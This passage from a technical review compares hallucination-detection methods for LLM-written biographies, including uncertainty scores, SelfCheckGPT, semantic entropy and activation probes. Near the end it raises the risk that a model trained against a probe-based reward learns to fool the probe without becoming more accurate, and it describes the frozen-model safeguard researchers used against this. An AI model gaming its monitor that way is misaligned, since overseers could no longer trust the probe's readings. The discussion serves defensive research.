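Part of Focus's advantage probably comes from this filter, not from uncertainty. Nouns, proper nouns and numbers make up 40% of the words in HalluEntity, and about a third of them are in hallucinated units, compared with roughly 21% of all words. Without using a language model's probabilities, a program that gave each of these words a score of 1 and every other word 0 would have an AUROC of about 0.64, counted by word. That is higher than likelihood's 0.57, which is counted by unit.

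SAR has the opposite weakness and misses many wrong names. One biography describes a politician named Diaz as vice mayor of Santa Cruz. SAR gives "Santa Cruz" a low score because deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the meaning of the sentence, even though the full name carries much of the sentence's information.

### Why errors can look certain

In HalluEntity, errors become more common towards the end of a sentence, but the likelihood score raises fewer false alarms and misses more errors in the last six words than in the first six. Earlier words narrow down what can follow, whether or not they are true.

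A generated biography of the footballer Fernandinho says he moved to the "Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", which the dataset labels as hallucinated. Likelihood gives the opening words "Fernandinho began" higher hallucination scores than the club and the year. The club scores lower because Shakhtar Donetsk is one of the few plausible names after "Ukrainian club". Focus catches the later words because it carries hallucination scores forward from earlier ones. However, this also raises the scores of correct words, so its false positive rate increases through the sentence.

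All five scores do badly when errors are rare. In the 54 biographies with fewer than 10% of units hallucinated, the best F1 for each was only around 0.2. Part of the drop comes from the rarity of errors, which lowers precision. With the same recall and false positive rate, on a biography with 2 wrong units out of 120, Focus would find one or perhaps both of them but also flag about 22 correct units. Biographies from newer models would be closer to this case.

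### The scoring models did not write the text

A more basic problem with using HalluEntity to test uncertainty is that GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, but the 17 open models supplied the probabilities. A high uncertainty score therefore means that Llama or Gemma would have been unlikely to produce a word, but GPT-3.5 may not have been guessing. If GPT-3.5 had learned an obscure person's birthplace and Llama had not, the right answer would get a high score.

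Yeh and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that most large models have similar architectures and overlapping training data. They also generated biographies with three open models and compared the scores from the model that wrote each biography with those from other models. Correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 for likelihood and from 0.80 to 0.98 for entropy.

These correlations are high, but none of the three writers was GPT-3.5. The correlations also cover all tokens, so they could be high mainly because models make similar predictions about grammar, while the test depends on names and dates. Phi-2 had the lowest correlations with all three writers, yet it was the best of the 17 models at finding errors by likelihood and entropy, which is odd if a substitute works by approximating the writer's own uncertainty.

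Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages about people using GPT-3's own probabilities and those of a substitute model, LLaMA 30B. When they used average likelihood, the correlation between passage scores and human ratings was 0.57 with GPT-3's probabilities and 0.22 with LLaMA's. When they used the least likely token in each sentence, the correlations were 0.58 and −0.23, so LLaMA's scores tended to rank the passages in reverse order. Other substitute models did little better than chance at finding wrong sentences.

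LLaMA's entropy was more useful. It matched GPT-3's at finding wrong sentences, though not at ranking passages. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, whose entropy was approximate because its interface returned the probabilities of only the top five tokens.

Obeso and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each model's text with that model's own probabilities. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity here is $1/p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, so it ranks tokens exactly as the likelihood score does. Entropy had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.71 for the same models. All four results are well above the 0.57 that likelihood and entropy both reached on HalluEntity.

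Using the writing model's own probabilities may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also differ in other ways. Obeso and colleagues score mostly names, dates and numbers, leave out words such as "on", and take the highest token score instead of the average. Their labels also come from Claude with web search instead of human fact-checks. Separating these causes would require scoring the same biographies, with the same labels, using both the writing model's probabilities and a substitute model's.

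The scores are weak in practice, even when they use the probabilities of the model that wrote the biography. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities, perplexity found 36% of the wrong ones for the smaller Llama and 30% for the larger. In a biography with 40 entities, 6 of them wrong, it would find about two errors and raise three or four false alarms.

### Comparing a biography with other attempts

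Commercial models often don't reveal their token probabilities, but anyone can ask for the same biography again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, looks for inconsistency of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Generate the biography to be checked, choosing likely tokens throughout.
2. Generate 20 more from the same request, with more randomness.
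3. Compare each sentence of the original with each of the 20 samples.
4. Average the results to get a score between 0 and 1 for the sentence.

In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 samples don't support the sentence about Flaherty's birth and the rest do, its score is 0.75. A second version needs less computation because it uses a small model trained to detect contradictions. The version that needs the least computation finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples, assuming that a detail appearing only once or twice is probably invented.

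The test set consisted of sentences GPT-3 wrote about WikiBio subjects, and 73% of the sentences contained an error. The table shows AUPRC for finding the wrong sentences and for finding the accurate ones, and the correlation between passage scores and human ratings.

| Method | Wrong sentences | Accurate sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| GPT-3's own average likelihood | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
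| Rarest word in 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction model | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Language model as judge | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Sampling clearly did better than token probabilities here. However, the 0.93 can't be compared with Focus's 0.40 on HalluEntity, because random flags would score 0.73 on the first dataset and 0.15 on HalluEntity.

The best version also takes a lot of computation, since checking a passage of about eight sentences required generating 20 extra passages and asking the judge about 160 questions. Using 4 samples instead of 20 reduced the passage correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. Giving the judge the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the correlation to 0.86, so agreement between samples does not fully replace a source.

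Like a sentence label, a sentence score can't show which detail is wrong. Token scores are hard to compute from samples because each sample has its own wording and order, and may leave out the birthplace. The second biography has no token that corresponds to "Pensacola" in the first. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues left sampling methods out of their tests.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure inconsistency between meanings instead of wordings. The method samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. With $P(c \mid x)$ as the total probability of the answers in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy of a question $x$ is

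$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x).$$

When the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each cluster replaces $P(c \mid x)$. If ten answers all give Flaherty's birth year as 1942 in different words, they form one cluster and the entropy is 0. If four answers say 1942, three say 1949 and the other three each name a different year, the entropy is about 1.4.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy over word sequences. The grouping of answers by meaning can be too strict. Asked when a television service started, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the program treated these as different meanings.

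The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Neither it nor SelfCheckGPT can detect a false birth date that a model learned from its training text and gives every time.

If a model regenerates one sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family the first time and their profession the next, so the answers differ even if both are true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer, such as "When was Flaherty born?" GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over each claim's questions.

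The method was tested on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. It had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, either directly or after showing it alternative answers. The sample is small, and the method still scores rewritten claims rather than the words in the biography.

### Resampling a single entity

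Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to score one entity in the original text. They cut the text just before the entity and have the model write ten continuations from there, each up to twice the entity's length. GPT-4.1 then judges which continuations mean the same thing. For Flaherty's birthplace, the model would complete "born on December 18, 1949, in" ten times, and ten different towns would give the highest possible score.

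The table compares the results with those of the simpler scores. Each cell gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, followed by the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| LongFact++ (long answers, including biographies) | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
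| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.81 |

On long answers, semantic entropy was no better than perplexity by this measure, although it takes far more computation. Checking forty entities would require 400 continuations and 1,800 pairwise comparisons. It had one advantage on LongFact, where it found 39% of the larger model's errors at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 30% for perplexity.

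Cutting the text off just before an entity doesn't fully solve the problem of order. After "appearing in films such as", ten continuations can still name different films and all be correct. The text before the cut also includes any earlier mistakes, so if it gives the wrong birth year, all ten continuations may give the same wrong age.

The short questions were easier partly because each has one answer. Obeso and colleagues also kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, which removed the borderline cases. Good results on trivia are therefore weak evidence that a score will work on biographies.

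Models were also better at recognizing their own hallucinations on trivia than in long answers. Obeso and colleagues picked sentences whose labelled entities were either all supported or all hallucinated, and asked the model that had written each sentence whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task helped only marginally.

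### Newer methods

Several later methods are meant to make sampling more precise. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores individual facts and gives each sentence the score of its most suspicious fact. On the WikiBio sentences, one version had an AUPRC of 0.92 for finding errors, about the same as SelfCheckGPT's best result. On a second set of 460 passages, another version scored 0.49, compared with 0.47 for SelfCheckGPT. The gain in accuracy is small, but an editor can learn more from a score for each fact than from a score for each sentence.

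*SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) includes a version of SelfCheckGPT's rare-word method modified to take meaning into account. This raised the AUPRC on WikiBio from 0.86 to 0.87, below the 0.93 that SelfCheckGPT's contradiction model reached in 2023.

*UT-ACA* (2026) mainly studies how models handle very long inputs. It uses synthetic biographies whose facts are known in advance, so nobody has to search Wikipedia to check an answer. A large open model compares each token of an answer with the known fact and labels it correct, hallucinated or unknown. However, the answering model receives the fact somewhere in its input, so the model's uncertainty may behave differently from uncertainty about a birthday missing from its training data.

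### Reliability across groups of people

A score can work well on average but be unreliable for particular kinds of people. Liu and Wu (2024) tested this in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, using generated biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a collection of real Google questions or the Wikipedia articles that answer them. They used Wikidata to sort these people into 77 overlapping groups by single attributes, such as sex, and by pairs of attributes.

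They tested whether confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. One of their scores was self-consistency, the share of additional biographies that contain the same claim. They averaged the squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. The square root of this average is a typical gap in percentage points, shown here for biographies by Llama 2 7B.

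| Confidence score | Gap for all people | Gap for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, uncorrected | 57 points | 65 points |
| After an ordinary correction | 1.5 points | 24 points |
| After a correction that uses the groups | 1.2 points | 8 points |

The ordinary correction fits a curve that converts raw scores $f$ into probabilities. It looks nearly perfect for the whole dataset, but in one group a typical confidence is off by 24 points. The other correction adds a term for each group $g$ in the collection $\mathcal{G}$:

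$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\Big(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 f + \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \lambda_g\, \mathbb{1}[\text{the person is in } g]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and the $\lambda$s are fitted to labelled claims. Picking the worst of 77 groups exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a small group can look bad by chance. But chance can't easily explain why the same measure falls from 24 points to 8 once the correction includes the groups. The pattern was similar for biographies by Mistral 7B and for two other confidence scores.

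Liu and Wu found similar but smaller failures with a method that deletes doubtful claims until the probability that every remaining claim in a biography is true reaches a chosen target. The method met this target almost exactly over all the people, but the average error across groups was as high as 10 percentage points in some tests. Including the groups reduced this error, though by less than it had improved calibration.

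The group correction can't help an editor decide which detail in a biography to check first. All the claims in one biography are about the same person, so they belong to the same groups. The correction raises or lowers their confidence scores together, which leaves the claims ranked in the same order.

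## Finding wrong entities from the model's internal activations

Before a model assigns a probability to "Pensacola", it computes thousands of other numbers, called activations, for every token of the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether a token is hallucinated. It doesn't require a web search or extra samples, and unlike a correction for groups of people, it can rank the entities within a single biography.

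### What a linear probe computes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list for token $i$ at a chosen layer, a linear probe computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and an offset $b$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If a layer had only the three activations 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 1, 0.5 and −2 with no offset, the total would be 0.5 and the probe would output 0.62. Training finds weights that give high outputs for hallucinated tokens and low ones for the rest.

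Obeso and colleagues attach the probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers. It uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Each token's score is ready while the model is computing the next token, so a program could highlight a suspicious birthplace as the biography appears.

### Training on "born in 2002"

The probe learns from answers with labelled entities. Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions, and built a set ten times larger called LongFact++. Most of the new questions cover 1,000 narrow topics, with 20 questions on each. The rest include about 1,000 requests for text with references, 500 questions about landmark court cases, and the 500 biography requests. They avoided obscure court cases because models often declined to discuss them, and they removed refusals from the biographies.

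The two Llama models each generated 8,000 long answers for training, and three other open models generated 2,000 each. Claude labelled the entities in these answers using web search. Another 3,000 short answers to trivia questions brought the total to about 25,000.

The usual way to train such a classifier is to penalise every token whose score is far from its label. For a token with label $y$ (1 if hallucinated, 0 if not) and score $p$, the penalty, called binary cross-entropy, is

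$$\text{BCE}(y,p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } y = 1,\\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if } y = 0.\end{cases}$$

This works badly when the marked span is longer than the error. Suppose a biography says "born in 2002" about someone born in 2004, and the model splits the phrase into "born", "in", "20" and "02". Only "02" is wrong, but all four tokens are labeled 1. A probe that scored them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 would have found the exact error, but its total penalty would be 6.3, nearly all of it for not flagging the three correct tokens.

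Obeso and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that depends only on the highest score in each span. Here it is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.1$. If the birth year were correct, the same scores would give a penalty of 2.3, because in a correct span every token should score low. The full loss combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\Big(y_s,\ \max_{i\in s} p_i\Big).$$

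The first sum covers all tokens $i$ and the second all marked spans $s$. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later focuses on the token with the strongest signal in each span. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside a marked span and 1 elsewhere, which keeps the many easy tokens outside the spans from dominating the loss. The lower weight outside the spans also reduces the penalty for flagging an error that Claude failed to mark.

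### Changing the model to make errors easier to read

A linear probe leaves the model as it is. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which keeps a layer's original weights $W$ fixed and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Training adjusts them together with the probe, which changes the activations to make errors easier to detect. But the model also uses those activations to write, so its text changes too.

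After unrestricted LoRA training of Llama 3.1 8B, another model rated the altered version's answers above the original's in only 35.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%.

The remedy is to also penalize the difference between the altered model's token probabilities and the original model's. When this penalty had the same weight as the probe's loss, the altered model won 52.8% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU. The AUROC for detection fell only slightly, from 0.894 without the penalty to 0.890, and was still higher than the linear probe's 0.854.

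Most of the published LoRA results, including the ones below, come from a different setting with a much weaker restraint, which gave the smaller Llama a win rate of 34.4%. Getting those exact detection scores without worse writing would require generating the text with the original model and running the altered copy on it alongside, which roughly doubles the computation.

### How many wrong entities the probes find

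The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with semantic entropy for comparison. The last column shows how many errors the LoRA probe finds at a threshold that flags 10% of correct items.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Errors found by LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| LongFact++ | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 78% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
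| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

At the LongFact rates, in a biography with 40 entities, 6 of them wrong, the LoRA probe would find about four of the errors and flag three or four correct entities, so roughly half of its flags would be false. Perplexity would find about two of the errors at the same false positive rate. If only one of the 40 entities were wrong, which is closer to what OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking without browsing, the probe would catch that error about seven times in ten, and it would flag about four correct entities whether or not it caught the error.

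Obeso and colleagues report no score for biographies alone. Their closest result is for LongFact++, whose test questions they drew evenly from medicine, law, citations and biographies. For the smaller Llama, they also found similar AUROCs across types of named entity. This suggests that text full of names and dates isn't especially hard for the probe, but it doesn't show how the probe's accuracy varies with the subject's fame.

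These figures cover only the spans that Claude marked. If the probe flagged "actor" in a sentence where Claude had marked only the name and the date, a reader watching the highlights appear would see the false alarm, but the figures wouldn't include it.

Errors in the labels also make the scores a less reliable measure of detection. Suppose 15 of 100 entities are wrong and Claude's labels are as unreliable as they were on planted errors. Claude would label 12 of the wrong entities and about 13 correct ones as hallucinated, and leave the other 3 wrong ones unmarked. A perfect detector would flag the 12 but not the 13, so when scored against these labels it would seem to find only about half of the errors, and its AUROC would be about 0.74.

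The LoRA probe's 0.90 is higher than that. One possible reason is that Llama's answers contained many more errors. With 40 wrong entities in 100, a perfect detector would reach 0.89. Claude's labels may also be better on ordinary text than on the planted test. But the probe may have learned some of Claude's mistakes, such as flagging true facts that are hard to find online. That would raise its score in the table while making it less useful to an editor.

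Other researchers have reused the questions and labels. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small neural network detected hallucinated tokens better than a linear probe and took less time to train. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses the labels to judge whole answers, and counts an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its spans are "Not Supported". The median answer has 13 or 14 spans, so two "Not Supported" spans are enough. This rule doesn't count "Insufficient Information" spans as errors, but Obeso and colleagues treat them as hallucinated, so the two sets of scores measure different things.

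The best independent support comes from *Features as Rewards* (2026), by Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire. They trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B, using answers to LongFact++ questions and new labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Their probe reads the activations across a whole entity and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had picked out.

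In live use, nobody has marked the entities in advance, so a second probe has to find where each one begins and ends. Despite the higher AUROC, the two probes together caught only 56% of the hallucinations at a fixed threshold, and 85% of their flags were correct. With a lower threshold, they would have caught more hallucinations but also raised more false alarms.

### One model reading another's text

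A probe can run on a different model from the one that wrote the biography. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for five models and tested each probe on text by the other four. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text by the probe's own model.

The reading model has no access to the writing model's activations, so these probes can't use them to detect guessing. They must rely on something in the text itself, or on whether its facts match what the reading model learned in training. Two further results fit the second explanation. Probes on larger models did better on text from every writing model, though they also had more trainable parameters. Every probe also did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text includes true facts that smaller models never learned.

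Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that a model reading a text could match or beat the model that wrote it at locating the first token of an error, even when the reader was smaller. This would be unexpected if detection depended only on a model's knowledge. The models were small, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and all of them had difficulty locating the first wrong token. On text by SmolLM2, the most precise version was right in 54% of the cases it flagged and found 23% of the first wrong tokens. That precision is far above chance, because only 2.4% of the tokens began an error.

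The F1 was higher for the later tokens of an error, at 0.80 on text by TinyLlama, but flagging every token would already give 0.73 because 57% of the tokens in that test set continued an error. The first token matters most to a reader, since a warning after "Pensacola, Florida" comes too late to keep the error out of the sentence.

Transfer between models lets outsiders check biographies from a commercial model that runs only on its owner's servers. They can't read that model's activations, but they can feed its biographies to an open model and probe that instead. This requires an extra pass over the text. The open model may also contain less information about obscure people than the model that wrote the biographies, which can lead to correct details being flagged as errors.

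A probe trained on long answers also works well on short ones. On trivia, a linear probe trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of one trained on trivia. But on long answers, a probe trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below one trained on long answers, no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. This gap is a drawback because trivia is much cheaper to label than biographies.

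The mathematics result is the most surprising, because a solution contains no people or dates to recognise. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token and suggest that the probe picks up a broader signal of correctness. But the probe could also do fairly well by responding to difficulty, since hard problems tend to need longer solutions, which have more tokens that might score high. By contrast, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors of this kind fail on data unlike their training data.

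### Familiar is not the same as true

If probes mainly detect missing knowledge, they should struggle with errors that a model makes about people it knows well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models complete short statements. For example, a model might wrongly give Barack Obama's birthplace as "Chicago", a city with strong links to him. For an unknown Brenda Johnston, it might give "Portland", which has no link to her.

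To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if blocking changed the prediction more than it did on average for correct answers. The results for Llama 3 8B are AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

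| Detector | Errors unconnected to the subject | Errors associated with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Some of this gap follows from the definition, because the researchers selected associated errors for resembling correct answers in one internal respect. These errors are concentrated among famous subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unconnected errors, compared with 1% and 94% for those with the fewest views. Associated errors, which are hard to detect with probes, therefore made up about three in ten errors about famous subjects and one in a hundred about obscure ones.

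Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately produced the same weakness. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city, and trained small models on their biographies. A setting $\rho$ controlled how often a surname determined an attribute, as when a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. At $\rho = 0$, the attributes were random and some detectors worked well. At $\rho = 0.9$, linear probes and scores based on token probabilities performed much worse.

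Detector performance declined similarly on real questions with two newer open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Wang and colleagues measured how often the entities named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When they appeared together most often, most detectors did barely better than guessing. In biographies, detectors would be most likely to miss errors about people whose lives don't match what their names suggest, such as a woman with a Russian surname who was born in Lisbon.

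Work on invented names supports the same conclusion. Brzezinka found that the near-perfect separation of famous from invented athletes also held for writers and musicians. Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model, but results varied so much between models that Brzezinka calls this finding "suggestive rather than established". However, these probes used activations from the question, before the model had answered, so they had less information than a probe applied to the birth date itself.

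Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, tried a test that needs no trained probe. They added random noise to the numbers that represent a name and measured how much Llama 2's predictions changed, where 0 means no change. The average was 0.21 for answers about things that don't exist, 0.92 for correct answers about real ones and 1.36 for wrong answers about real ones. The size of the change therefore shows whether the model is using any knowledge of the name, but not whether the answer is right.

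In a second measurement, the noise made the words of correct answers less probable on average and the words of wrong answers about real things slightly more probable. The comparison used only 12 answers of each kind, and Llama 2 is an old model.

### Asking the model instead

Models may not be able to report their errors reliably, even if their activations contain information about them. When Obeso and colleagues asked models to judge sentences from the models' own long answers, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, with the larger Llama doing better than the smaller one. The researchers chose their wording after trying many, and they asked about whole sentences because questions about single spans had worked even less well.

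*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tested models on sentences about people in which a detail, such as a home town, had been replaced with a false one. Models caught more of the false sentences on topics where they could give more of the right answers themselves. Asking a model whether a sentence is true is therefore least useful for obscure people, about whom models make the most errors.

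Prasad and colleagues found a similar gap between Gemma's own ratings and the scores of a probe on its activations. They generated up to 256 corrections for each error and picked the one with either the highest rating from Gemma, on a scale of 1 to 10, or the highest probe score. With 256 corrections to choose from, the one picked by probe score was successful nearly 15 percentage points more often.

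### Stopping when the probe fires

A program that reads the scores as they appear can stop the model mid-answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

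| Out of 1,000 questions | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. It might be for accusations of crime, but few people would use a reference work that left out half of its correct information. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy among the questions it answered rose even more, from 19.7% to 48.8%, but with the probe it attempted only 2.2% of the questions. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy doubled, but only from 5.5% to 11.3%.

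A program that stopped at the first alarm would rarely finish a biography. If a biography has 34 correct entities and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms is $0.9^{34}$, or about 3%. The program would have to remove or correct individual details instead.

### Using probes to train the model

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that being able to detect hallucinations from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to reduce them by changing those activations. A single component of a small model could separate obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal reflects how well the model knows an entity and not only whether the entity exists. But the direction in the activations that revealed hallucination differed from the one that controlled it, and interventions failed.

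Prasad and colleagues used probes as a source of rewards instead. Their system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the entities in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each is hallucinated.
2. When the second probe fires, Gemma chooses whether to keep the detail, retract it or correct it, and writes the new text.
3. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the result.
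4. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The full system, which generated 32 possible repairs for each flagged detail and kept the best, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, while 13 came from the repairs themselves and 35 from their effect on the rest of the answer. Goodfire describes the repairs as inline, meaning that the model writes them into the text and then continues, so a corrected birth year could prevent a wrong age at death later on. However, the model also became more cautious, making about 59 checkable claims per answer instead of 64.

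Without the repairs, the trained model produced as many claims as before training, so its 10% improvement didn't come from producing fewer claims. Of every 100 hallucinations, the system missed 44, detected but mishandled 24, retracted 20 and corrected 12.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check the same responses by web search. But a model trained against a probe might learn to produce activations that the probe misclassifies, without becoming more accurate. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from an unchanged copy of the original Gemma, whose activations the trained model could influence only through the text it wrote.

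The fall in errors suggests that this worked, at least over 360 training steps. But Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers. The researchers checked samples by hand, but any consistent mistake by Gemini, such as rejecting true facts about little-known people, would affect the training and the test in the same way.
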